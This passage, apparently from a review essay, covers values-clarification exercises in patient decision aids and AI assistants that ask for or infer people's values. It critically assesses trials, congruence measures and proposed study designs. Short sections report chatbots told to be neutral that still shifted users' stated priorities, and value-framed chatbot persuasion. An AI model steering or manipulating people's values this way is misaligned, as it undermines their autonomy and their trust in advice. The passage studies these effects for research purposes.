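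Whoever designs the exercise decides which outcomes it includes. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, August 2026) described 50 studies of exercises that produce numbers. Patients could add their own outcomes in only three, and could choose from a longer list in two more. A fixed list can remind people of things they would have forgotten, as it did for the students Bond and colleagues studied, but a patient whose main worry is who will look after her husband during her recovery can't include it if it isn't on the list.

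### What the exercise adds to the information

Trials of whole decision aids cannot show what the values exercise contributes. In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues updated the standard review of these trials for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. According to *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool*, 209 studies show that decision aids improve knowledge, reduce decisional conflict and help people take part in decisions. Clear information alone could produce much of this benefit.

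Witteman and colleagues left out trials that did not test the values exercise separately from the rest of the decision aid. From 30,648 records, they kept 33 articles describing randomised trials of 43 exercises. The comparison groups had either no exercise or an implicit one. The reviewers counted these as the same, because almost every decision aid already sets out benefits and harms in an organised way.

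A meta-analysis of 43 trials pooled results for two outcomes, including values congruence, for which 11 trials had usable figures. The exercises lowered the share of choices that went against stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one fewer such choice for every 25 people.

The other outcome was decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of discomfort about a choice. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, it covers feeling unsure which option is best, uninformed about the options, unclear about which benefits and harms matter most, or unsupported in deciding. In the 14 trials with complete data, the exercises reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.29). In a later experiment on lung cancer, the standard deviation was about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so a reduction of this size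 would be about three points.

Results were more consistent across trials for congruence than for decisional conflict. I², which estimates how much of the variation among results goes beyond chance, was a low 28% for congruence and 67% for decisional conflict. The average of 0.20 for decisional conflict therefore probably combines exercises that helped more with others that hardly helped.

Eight of the studies had a high risk of bias on one point, mostly because participants could tell which group they were in. This can bias answers to a questionnaire about feelings, since someone who has just done a values exercise may report that her values are clear because she thinks they should be. The congruence analysis included none of these eight studies. In 18 of the 43 trials (42%), people made an imaginary decision, and in three it was unclear whether the decision was real. The other 22 counted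 as real, but that category included people who were only likely to face the decision soon. The reviewers found no difference between real and imaginary decisions, but they warn that their main results depend heavily on fairly similar groups of people making imaginary ones.

### Trials behind the averages

Several of the trials found no benefit. O'Connor and colleagues (1999) had women consider the pros and cons of hormone therapy after the menopause, and the exercise had no effect on the clarity of their values, the congruence of their choices with those values or their decisional conflict. Sheridan and colleagues (2010) tested rating and ranking with 137 men deciding how to prevent heart disease. Decisional conflict fell and the men felt their choices fitted their values better whether or not they did the exercise, so the information probably caused both changes. An exercise for 407 parents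 deciding about flu vaccination made no difference to congruence either.

Epstein and colleagues (2018) tested a structured discussion with 99 people who had advanced gastrointestinal cancer. The discussion improved communication about their future care, but it did not change decisional conflict or well-being, and it left people more distressed. This does not show that anyone deliberated badly, since a patient may be distressed because she has understood something important about her illness. But it does show that an exercise can burden patients, which researchers will miss if they measure only congruence.

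The best evidence that talking about values can change treatment came from Kennedy and colleagues (2002), who studied 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding. Information alone did not affect which treatments they had. When women also discussed their preferences, fewer had the more invasive treatment, satisfaction was higher and overall costs were lower, although clinicians more often reported that consultations took longer than usual.

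A change in treatment doesn't necessarily mean that people chose better. Myers and colleagues (2003) found that an exercise reduced prostate cancer screening overall, but screening rose among African American men and fell among white men. Either change could be an improvement, depending on what the men wanted. The same caution applies to lung cancer screening. *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening* (Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine randomised trials and found that decision tools about doubled the odds of having the screening. Uptake rose both with tools that included an explicit values exercise and with tools that didn't address values, so the exercise was not needed for the increase.

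Stating values is more obviously useful when someone else may have to apply them. Matheis-Kraft and colleagues (1997) tested a discussion with 60 women over 70 about the care they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Each had a relative or friend who might have to decide for her. Whether the discussion improved agreement between the women and these proxies depended on which statistic the researchers used.

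### Stating values, trading them off and seeing the fit

Some of the exercises that reduced incongruent choices had people state their values, made them trade some of one thing for another, and showed them the treatment that fitted best. A series of experiments using a hypothetical case of colon cancer tested these parts separately.

*Give Me Colostomy or Give Me Death* (Kulpa, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005) describes a problem from earlier research. Most people rated death as worse than any of the possible complications of colon surgery, including a colostomy, in which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. But people then chose treatments with a higher risk of death to avoid the complications.

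Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, tested 11 ways of reducing this inconsistency in six online experiments with nearly 6,700 Americans. In the largest, 2,033 people began by saying whether they would rather die or have a colostomy. They then imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations that were identical except that one carried a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other an extra 4% chance of death. The control group chose immediately. The other groups first moved two sliders to show how much they cared about avoiding a colostomy and avoiding death.

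| Exercise before the choice | People who chose against their earlier answer |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Two independent sliders | 23% |
| Linked sliders, so that raising one lowered the other | 17% |
| Independent sliders, with bars showing how well each operation fitted | 18% |
| Linked sliders and bars | 14% |

Stating values on independent sliders made no difference. Someone could push both sliders to the top and learn nothing about the choice. Linking the sliders and showing the fit each helped by a similar amount. With about 400 people per group, the difference between 17% and 18% could easily be chance. Doing both worked best, with about one fewer inconsistent choice per 12 or 13 people than in the control group.

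All participants, including the control group, had already stated a value by answering the question about death and colostomy. The experiment therefore compares people who stated a value once with people who stated it again in more detail, and it cannot show what would have happened if participants had stated no value. More than a fifth of the control group contradicted their stated value almost at once, so a clear statement was not enough to prevent inconsistency.

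Across the series, rating scales and lists of pros and cons reduced decisional conflict but did not make choices more congruent with people's stated values. Strategies that used a mathematical model to show people which option fitted their values made choices more congruent, and also reduced decisional conflict in the experiments that measured it. People can evidently feel surer of a decision without making it more consistent with the values they have stated. The researchers conclude that measuring decisional conflict is no substitute for measuring congruence, even if decisional conflict matters in its own right.

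The scenario also makes consistency unusually easy to judge. Because both risks are 4%, a person only needs to know which outcome is worse. Suppose instead that one operation carried a 20% chance of a colostomy and the other an extra 1% chance of death. On a simple calculation, someone who considered death ten times as bad as a colostomy would do better to accept the extra risk of death (1 × 10 against 20 × 1). The software would need that ratio to display the right match, and the way a question is asked affects people's answers about ratios much more than their answers about which outcome is worse.

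The 2021 review by Witteman and colleagues partly supports the idea that exercises work by showing people how well each option fits their values. Multi-criteria decision analysis, which always calculates this fit, led to more congruent choices than other exercises did. But the review found no significant difference between exercises that showed people the implications of their values and those that didn't, or between exercises that forced trade-offs and those that didn't. With only 11 trials, on different diseases and with different measures, such comparisons can easily miss a real effect or produce a false one. In the five studies that compared exercises directly, those that showed the fit did somewhat better.

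### A conjoint exercise for lung cancer

Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 Dutch people with a current or past cancer other than lung cancer to imagine having early lung cancer. They could choose between surgery and a precisely aimed form of radiotherapy, which offered about the same chance of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group did no values exercise, and another ranked six features of the treatments.

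The third group did a conjoint exercise with 12 pairs of unnamed treatments. In one pair, one treatment had severe side effects and a high certainty of success, while the other had almost no side effects and a low certainty of success. Participants marked on a nine-point scale how strongly they preferred one or the other, and the software used their answers to choose the next pair. At the end, it showed them which features mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best.

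| Group | People | Decisional conflict (0 to 100) | Feeling clear about values (0 to 100) | Preference (0 surgery, 10 radiotherapy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 99 | 20.2 | 81.6 | 6.3 |
| Ranking | 95 | 20.7 | 84.7 | 6.1 |
| Conjoint | 88 | 24.6 | 80.8 | 5.0 |

Decisional conflict and clarity were the main outcomes, and neither differed significantly between the groups. People already felt clear about their values without an exercise, which left little room for improvement. The conjoint exercise did change people's preferences, moving the average from the radiotherapy side of the scale to the middle. The researchers describe this as a shift towards radiotherapy in their results, but the scores and their discussion indicate a shift towards surgery. They suggest that the exercise may have made surgery's main advantage, greater certainty of success, more noticeable.

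The effect on decisional conflict also depended on how good people thought they were with numbers. Among those with less confidence, the conjoint group had less conflict than the group with no exercise, but among those with more confidence, the conjoint group had more conflict. This was an exploratory analysis, so another trial would need to confirm the finding.

People in the conjoint group had about 2.4 times the odds of preferring the treatment that fitted their values, a measure called congruence, compared with people who did no exercise (the researchers report the inverse, 0.42). The researchers had not preregistered this measure. They added it after collecting the data, prompted by newer research, and described it as a proxy.

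The researchers also worked out people's values differently across the groups. In the ranking group and the group with no exercise, they judged which treatment each person ought to prefer by the feature that person ranked first, or by the second if survival came first. The group with no exercise did this ranking only after stating a preference. For the conjoint group, the researchers used the feature that the software gave the highest value.

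The order of the questions probably doesn't explain the result. People who rank features after choosing can justify their choice, which should make the group with no exercise look more congruent, not less. A more serious problem is that the groups' values were measured differently. In each conjoint pair, the treatment on the left stood for radiotherapy and the one on the right for surgery, although the labels were hidden. The researchers therefore inferred the conjoint group's values from 12 comparisons much like the choice that followed, but inferred the other groups' values from an abstract ranking. Similar questions tend to get similar answers, so the conjoint group could have scored higher even if its members understood their values no better.

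### When the exercise shapes the yardstick

A more general problem with congruence is that a values exercise may help to produce both the patient's values and her choice, in which case their agreement may only show that she followed the display. For example, the woman with arthritis rates her outcomes, sees that treatment with physical exercises matches best, and chooses it. If she had divided points instead, she would have seen that the operation matched best and might have chosen that. A researcher who compared each choice with the values she had just stated would record perfect congruence both times, even though she would have had opposite treatments.

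Values exercises influence what people say they value. In 2013, Pignone and colleagues tested two of them with men considering prostate cancer screening. After rating and ranking, the men gave more importance to the chance of dying. After a series of choices between imaginary tests, slightly fewer picked it as the most important consideration. Neither exercise changed whether they intended to be screened. A congruence score could therefore rise or fall because stated values changed, even if the decision stayed the same. Such changes in stated values would be expected if people partly construct their preferences as they answer.

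One remedy is to record values before the exercise begins, as the largest colon cancer experiment did. The sliders therefore cannot have influenced the stated values that the researchers compared with participants' choices. The experiment is good evidence that displaying trade-offs and fit makes people act more in line with values they stated earlier. But the researchers had to assume that those values were valid and stayed the same during the experiment. They would score a participant as inconsistent if she thought harder about living with a colostomy and changed her mind. Recording values first also gives the comparison group a small values exercise, which could hide part of the effect.

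Defenders of the exercises can also reply that something always shapes patients' preferences. A surgeon who describes the operation first, or a leaflet that puts survival in large type, also influences what patients care about, and less openly than a set of sliders does. This is a fair argument for using a well-designed exercise, but it makes congruence less useful as a test. If the exercise is meant to improve people's values by making them think, researchers need another way to tell whether it has.

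Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that decision analysis may do well on congruence partly because the exercise resembles the outcome measure. They also note that researchers disagree about whether anyone can measure what matters to a person. They still recommend reporting congruence, along with decisional conflict, the decision and regret.

Measuring regret avoids the circularity because researchers do it later and do not compare the result with stated values. In the 2021 review, regret fell in trials by Feldman-Stewart et al., Jayadevappa et al. and Peinado et al., but not in those by Hess et al. or Kuppermann et al. Timing may partly explain the difference, since in one trial the benefit did not appear until a year after people had carried out their decision.

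*Patient explicit consideration of tradeoffs* (Care That Fits, 2020) compares patients with rectal cancer who had done a values exercise with those who had not. Those who had done the exercise felt no clearer about their values, and even they rarely told the doctor their views on the treatment. But they later felt less regret about the decision, and incontinence and sexual problems affected them less six months after treatment. The suggested explanation is that weighing these harms beforehand helped them live with the consequences, which fits the idea that an exercise can prepare people for a loss without changing their choice. However, regret is also an imperfect measure of how good a decision was, because patients who remember thinking carefully may feel less to blame for a bad result whether or not they chose well.

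### Newer reviews and the first steps with language models

The review van Til and colleagues published in August 2026 is more cautious than the 2021 review. They call the evidence on effectiveness sparse and mixed. Only 13 of their 50 studies were experiments, and they found that decisional conflict fell in three of seven controlled comparisons. Unlike Witteman's group, they could not conclude that showing people more about their own preferences made choices more congruent. Only two of the studies recorded the intended choice both before and after the exercise. Their search ended in April 2023, so the review omits later studies, including the lung cancer experiment. They also did not assess the quality of the studies or pool the results. Their caution therefore reflects varied and incomplete evidence, and does not refute the earlier estimate of 4 percentage points.

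Reviewers disagree about the results of some individual trials. In 2012, de Achaval and colleagues tested a conjoint exercise with 208 people with knee arthritis. The 2021 review lists the exercise as reducing decisional conflict. Yılmaz and colleagues report that conflict fell during the trial, but that the groups did not differ significantly. Van Til's group describes the trial as showing no difference in one part of the review and counts it among the three successes in another. Information alone can reduce conflict over time, so only a difference between the groups would show that the exercise helped.

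In a 2025 study, *Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids*, Ayre, Jenkins and colleagues interviewed patients and clinicians. Both groups liked an interactive values exercise and thought it might give patients the confidence to ask questions, but the interviews could not test whether it did. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* describes a pilot trial that comes closer to such a test. People aged 60 or over with advanced cancer will receive either a digital values exercise or a general guide to communication, then take part in two simulated consultations with medical students playing oncologists. Researchers will be able to see whether a value the patient has stated comes up in the conversation and affects the decision.

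Language models, the software behind chatbots, could run such exercises as conversations. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* argues for using them in informed consent because they could adjust explanations to a patient's questions, use the patient's language and be available at home at any hour. Evidence of benefit is harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that, in surgical care, prospective evidence that AI systems help patients lags behind the systems' technical performance.

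Conversation with human staff has not been one of the stronger values exercises in trials. Witteman's review found no strong results for it and suggested that an unhurried, high-quality conversation may be hard to achieve in practice. A chatbot would have more time than a doctor. Because a chatbot that asks patients about their values will usually explain the treatments too, a trial should compare it with one that gives the same explanations without asking about values.

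## AI assistants that ask people for their values

Patients who fill in a values worksheet all answer the same questions, but an AI assistant can follow up on what someone has just said, disagree with it, and store the answers for later decisions. It can also skip the questions and infer a person's values from earlier choices or conversations. Researchers have begun to test such assistants, mostly on a few hundred people recruited online. The assistants usually do several things at once, so a good result may have little to do with stating values. How to interpret the result also depends heavily on what the comparison group did.

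### Discussing a decision criterion by criterion

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that asks for a person's view one criterion at a time. Participants judged whether a US university would admit applicants to a graduate programme, using invented profiles with details such as grades, test scores and recommendation letters. For each criterion, they moved a slider to show how much it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. After that, the assistant showed its own figures, which came from a statistical model. The participant and the assistant then discussed the criteria on which they differed, and either could revise their figures. GPT-3.5, an older language model, wrote the assistant's side of the discussion.

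The assistant revised its figure for an attribute by taking a weighted average:

new figure = [(1 − U) × model's figure + S × person's figure] / (1 − U + S)

U is the model's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, which the language model scored from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. Suppose the model counts an applicant's grades as +13 points and the person counts them as −5, with U at 0.2. A strong argument (S = 0.8) lowers the model's figure to +4, but a weak one (S = 0.2) lowers it only to +9.4. Giving stronger arguments more weight is reasonable for a forecast. But if the sliders recorded values, articulate people would have more influence over their own rankings than inarticulate people with the same priorities.

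The experiment had 153 participants. Forty-eight used this assistant, 51 used a conventional one that showed a recommendation with an explanation, and 54 worked alone. Each person judged four applicants, whom the researchers had picked so that the model was right only about half the time.

| Outcome | Discussion | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
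| Followed the model when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Went against the model when it was right | 32% | 29% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The gain in accuracy was about 0.45 standard deviations, and neither group differed significantly from the people who worked alone. All of the gain came from rejecting bad advice, so its size depends on how often the advice is bad. On ordinary applicants, the model was right 80% of the time. If people followed good advice and rejected bad advice at the same rates with these applicants, the discussion group would score 65% and the other group 64%.

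The design does not isolate the effect of stating a view. Both groups with an assistant gave their own prediction before seeing the model's, but the discussion group also rated every attribute, saw the model's figures next to their own, argued about them and saw the model concede. Any of these could have made them more sceptical. They also mostly stated beliefs about which applicants get in, so Ma and colleagues could mark their answers right or wrong. One participant, though, gave extra weight to the personal statement because it was the only part in which applicants spoke in their own words, which is partly a value judgement about what ought to count.

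### Ranking actions from six numbers

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks users directly to rate, from 0 to 1, how important curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness are in their daily lives. A neural network, trained on nearly 12,000 household scenarios that GPT-4 wrote and scored, estimates how much each possible action serves or harms each value. The program then compares the actions two at a time on each value, weights the comparisons by the user's ratings, and ranks the actions by how well they do on average against the others.

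Before using a rating p, the program stretches it:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

The researchers do this because they think people give moderate ratings even when their preferences are strong. A rating of 0.4 becomes 0.27 and a rating of 0.6 becomes 0.73, so a value the user rated 1.5 times as important as another now counts 2.7 times as much. Near the top of the scale, differences shrink instead, and ratings of 0.8 and 1 become 0.95 and 0.99.

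Stretching a user's ratings with a formula can change how actions rank. Suppose a user rates fairness 0.6 and security 0.4, and that action X scores 0.4 higher than action Y on fairness but 0.7 lower on security. Y wins by 0.28 to 0.24 when the original ratings are used as weights, but X wins by 0.29 to 0.19 when the stretched ratings are used. Although the user stated her values explicitly, she has no way of knowing that the formula reversed the result.

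Forty people rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 household scenarios. The program's first choice matched theirs 46% of the time. GPT-5, which received the same ratings and two worked examples from other people, matched 38% of the time. A version of the program that ignored the ratings matched 32% of the time, so using them added about 14 percentage points. These figures may overstate how much the ratings help, because the researchers had asked participants to rank the actions with their stated values in mind. The study shows how well a program can use stated values, but it can't show whether stating them helps people choose, because every participant did so.

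The program put a different action first more than half the time, which is less surprising given how much six ratings leave out. A user cannot mention money, a promise to a friend or a chore she hates, or say that there are things she would never do whatever the benefit. Her single rating for fairness also has to cover every situation, although she may care a lot about fairness between her children and very little about who washes up.

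A much larger dataset suggests that the omissions matter. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data from 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as a response's length, its formatting and whether it contained a refusal, were at least as closely related to the ratings as the researchers' textual measures of the seven attributes. This may be partly because a computer can measure length exactly but can only approximate an abstract quality. The finding also leaves open whether people value longer answers or are merely impressed by them, so a designer who adds length to the list of criteria is assuming that people value it.

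### Telling an assistant or showing it

A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Ellis and Huang (2026) use this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to explain why an agent might do better by learning from people's past choices.

In one study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with real money at stake, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's earlier choices and another copy the instructions, and had each predict the new choices. The copy given the earlier choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the instructions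 71%. This difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a correct prediction per 13 choices. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions.

When an AI system wrote the instructions instead of the participants, the instructions predicted about as well as the choices did, so words can apparently carry the information. About half the participants communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and a quarter equally well through both. They were poor at telling which group they were in. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

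Choices had the largest advantage for people who showed an inconsistency named after the economist Maurice Allais. For example, someone may prefer 30 dollars for sure to an 80% chance of 40 dollars, but prefer a 20% chance of 40 dollars to a 25% chance of 30 dollars. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the standard theory of rational choice implies that their preference should stay the same.

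Ellis and Huang count an agent as correct when it predicts what the person later does. Someone might write "go for the higher average", mean it, and then take a guaranteed 30 dollars out of nervousness. An agent that followed her instruction would be marked wrong, even if she would have approved of its choice on reflection. The experiment therefore shows whether instructions or past choices better predict behaviour, but not which are closer to what people value. Because every participant both made choices and wrote instructions, it can't show whether writing the instructions changed later choices. When instructions and past choices led to conflicting predictions, Claude followed the instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the weight each gets depends partly on the model.

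Other systems infer values from ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted casually with a chatbot for a few weeks and then, in two-hour interviews, examined the picture it had built of their values. The researchers studied how people felt about being described this way and did not test whether the descriptions would help anyone make decisions.

### When reasons and choices disagree

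An assistant may find that a person's choices do not match her stated reasons. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using a 2020 survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In the survey, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators had marked the values mentioned in these explanations, and the researchers used the five most common.

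One method of inferring values from choices uses a table of which values are relevant to each policy. A value's score is the total number of points a person gave to the policies for which it is relevant. In an invented example, a woman gives 60 points to generating energy on a large scale in a few places and 40 to leaving matters to the market. She explains only the first choice, and mentions only protecting the landscape. The table lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to both policies, so that value scores 100.

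| Value | Score from her points | Score after using her explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 60 | 60 |
| Leadership | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 40 | 40 |
| Self-determination | 0 | 0 |

Her points suggest that cost matters most to her, but she didn't mention it. One of the researchers' methods gives priority to what she said. It assumes that cost was irrelevant to her choice of large-scale generation and removes those 60 points from the score for cost, which puts nature first. The justification comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who held that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. On this view, if the woman had valued low costs, she would have given them as a reason.

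This relies heavily on a short written answer, which may be incomplete. Bond and colleagues' students left out about half of the objectives they later ticked, and a resident might also leave out cost because it seems too obvious to mention. Some mismatches come from the table rather than the person. It lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so the points alone rank that value first, or tied for first, for everyone, however they divided their points.

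To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read residents' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. On those 122, a method that combined choices with explanations matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as a method that used only choices. But the evaluators had read the explanations, so their judgments would naturally favour a method that also used them, and nobody checked the results with the residents.

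Liscio and colleagues would have the system ask people about mismatches between their two rankings, one from points and one from explanations. It would start with the people whose rankings differ most and ask whether it had understood their explanation correctly. If not, they could correct it. If so, it could help them reflect and let them change their points or add reasons. Allowing both kinds of change is sensible, because either the choice or the explanation could be mistaken.

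So far the researchers have only simulated the first step, using the existing annotations in place of residents' replies. They have not tested how people respond when an assistant points out a contradiction between their reasons and their choice. In the simulation, starting with the people who had the largest mismatches improved the estimates no faster than picking people at random. This method tended to select people who had written little, because a short explanation leaves most values tied.

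Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied disagreement between a person and an adviser. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a standard values questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. The researchers assumed that someone whose answers put caring for others above achievement would favour going, and they built the advisers around that assumption.

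| Adviser | Recommendation and reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Agrees only with decision | Go, because it strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Agrees only with reasons | Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 8 percentage points more often than the one that shared both (95% confidence interval 3 to 14), and 10 points more often than the one that shared only their decision (4 to 16). The researchers suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued from values they already hold.

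Participants may also have chosen the adviser that recommended what they already intended to do, which the researchers never asked about. A woman who cares about her friends may still have intended to stay at home, and only the adviser classed as opposing her decision would have agreed with her. Participants who wanted to go would have split their choices between the other two advisers, which together received 60%. ValuePilot's modest record at predicting first choices from value ratings is a reason to take this explanation seriously. When two advisers recommended the same decision for different reasons, participants showed no significant preference between them, so shared reasons alone made no detectable difference.

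The preference for the opposing adviser weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks. People also refused all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Everyone had filled in the questionnaire, and Park and colleagues measured which adviser people picked, so the study does not show whether stating values or hearing a dissenting adviser leads to better decisions.

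### How an assistant can change the answer

An assistant that asks about values also chooses which considerations to raise and how to phrase them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether this matters when the assistant is instructed to be neutral. In the preregistered experiment, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas. After reading each one, they wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a values questionnaire. Some participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to support people's reasoning without recommending a decision or advocating any value. The control group instead read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had produced.

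After the conversations, people gave more weight to values that serve their own interests, such as achievement, than they had before, relative to values that concern other people. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations compared with the control group, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. People's opinions of the model did not predict how far they had shifted, so asking users whether they found an assistant fair would probably not reveal the problem.

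The control group had also read AI-written considerations, so the experiment isolates the effect of the conversation and may miss any influence the considerations had on both groups. Participants were advising strangers, and people may hold their values more firmly when making their own decisions. Even so, a temporary shift matters if the tool asks for weights while it lasts. In the clinic example, a board member gets site B if she gives access a weight of 0.55, but site A if the shift raises that weight to 0.6. If the tool stores her answer, it will keep using the shifted weight after her priorities have returned to normal.

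Once a system knows someone's values, it can also use them to persuade. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment in which 336 people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot. Each version of the chatbot used the same accurate facts but framed them in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. People's attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position when the framing fitted their values and away from it when the framing clashed with them. An honest assistant could use stated values to explain options in terms a person cares about, but a company selling one of the options could use the same values to choose its sales pitch.

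Designers sometimes word a question to influence the answer. People who train AI systems often ask volunteers which of two examples of behaviour is better, and the training algorithms rely on assumptions about how the volunteers decide. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers looked for wordings that would make volunteers' answers fit those assumptions. Two of the candidates, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", both sound like neutral requests for a preference.

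A different response is to accept that the assistant helps form preferences and to design it to do that well. *Beyond expert users* (2026) makes this case for shopping, where a customer may have no opinion about, say, the shoulder style of a sweater until someone explains the choices. In the paper's study, participants without a settled preference about a feature saw content about it and then either wrote down a preference or answered "I don't care". The researchers counted any written preference as successfully formed. This measure cannot distinguish a shopper who has found out what she likes from one who is repeating what she has just read. Asking again a week later, in different words, would help tell them apart.

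### Before the recommendation, after it or not at all

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing whether it matters when people state their values. In it, 149 people in India and the US wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Some first saw a chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers had made from the model's answers to 15 survey questions. All participants answered the same questions about themselves, either before or after writing. The study measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI system.

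| Own values survey | Chart of AI's values | People | Reliance, India | Reliance, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | None | 40 | 51% | 22% |
| After writing | Shown | 39 | 36% | 11% |
| Before writing | Shown | 34 | 41% | 20% |
| Before writing | Shown next to own values | 36 | 38% | 18% |

Only the group that took the survey after writing relied on the AI system significantly less than the first group (24% against 36% across both countries, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations). The researchers attribute this to the chart. But the chart was one of two differences between these groups, since the first group had also answered questions about their own values before writing. The significance test also appears to have treated each person's two texts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

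The second and third groups in the table differ only in when they took the survey. In both countries, people who stated their values first relied on the AI system more. Their writing was also less individual. About 60% of the texts from people who took the survey afterwards contained specific personal details, compared with only 29% to 40% of those from the three groups that took it first. The timing of the survey could explain this pattern at least as well as the chart does. Answering 15 questions about religion, trust and security may have led people to write in more general terms, or tired them. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the difference in reliance could also be due to chance.

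Gao and colleagues' findings therefore do not support the idea that stating values first makes people more independent of a machine. Their study also did not examine decisions. Someone who accepts fewer suggestions while writing about her favourite holiday writes more of the text herself, but she does not necessarily think better.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compared two versions of a conversational agent that people used to reflect on a personal decision. One version kept a profile of how the user was reflecting and adapted its questions, while the other had the same goals but no profile. The researchers did not ask participants to reach a decision, so the study could not show whether either version improved their decisions.

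None of these experiments isolates the effect of stating values on the quality of a decision. A trial that did could use employees choosing next year's health insurance. An assistant would show everyone the same table of plans and the same recommendation, and tell them that it did not depend on their answers. Otherwise, a benefit could come from a recommendation that fits the person better, and not from having stated any values. The trial would assign people at random to four groups:

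- The first group gets the table and the recommendation, with no questions.
- The second answers questions about what matters to them before seeing the recommendation.
- The third answers the same questions after seeing the recommendation but before choosing.
- The fourth spends the same amount of time asking factual questions about the plans.

The fourth group shows whether any benefit comes merely from spending longer on the decision. A second experiment could then measure the added benefit of using people's answers to make the recommendation.

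Values congruence would be a poor main outcome, because only some of the groups state their values before choosing and because it has the same circularity as in the trials with patients. If the table includes a dominated plan, like site D in the clinic example, a better outcome is whether people choose it. Choosing that plan is a mistake unless the person cares about something the table leaves out, which the researchers can ask about afterwards. They could also test whether people remember what they gave up, and ask a year later whether they would choose the same plan again.

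To detect steering, researchers would have the assistant mention low premiums first to half of the people it questions and a wide choice of doctors first to the other half. If the order changes the priorities people state and the plans they choose, the questions have helped to shape both. If stating values reduced the share of people who choose the inferior plan from 20% to 15%, such a trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

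## Groups that write down or model their priorities together

A clinic board has to settle on one site, unlike employees choosing health insurance, who can each take a different plan. When a group states its values, its members may understand one another's priorities better, come closer to agreement, see the procedure as fairer, or make a different decision. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a board may consider its procedure fair while still disagreeing about access and cost, or it may learn a lot about its disagreements and still choose the same site.

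A group can also combine its members' values without discussing them. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) contrasts social choice theory, which combines preferences by calculation, with deliberation theory, in which people weigh and discuss competing views. The first system described here relied mostly on calculation.

### A food charity's allocation algorithm

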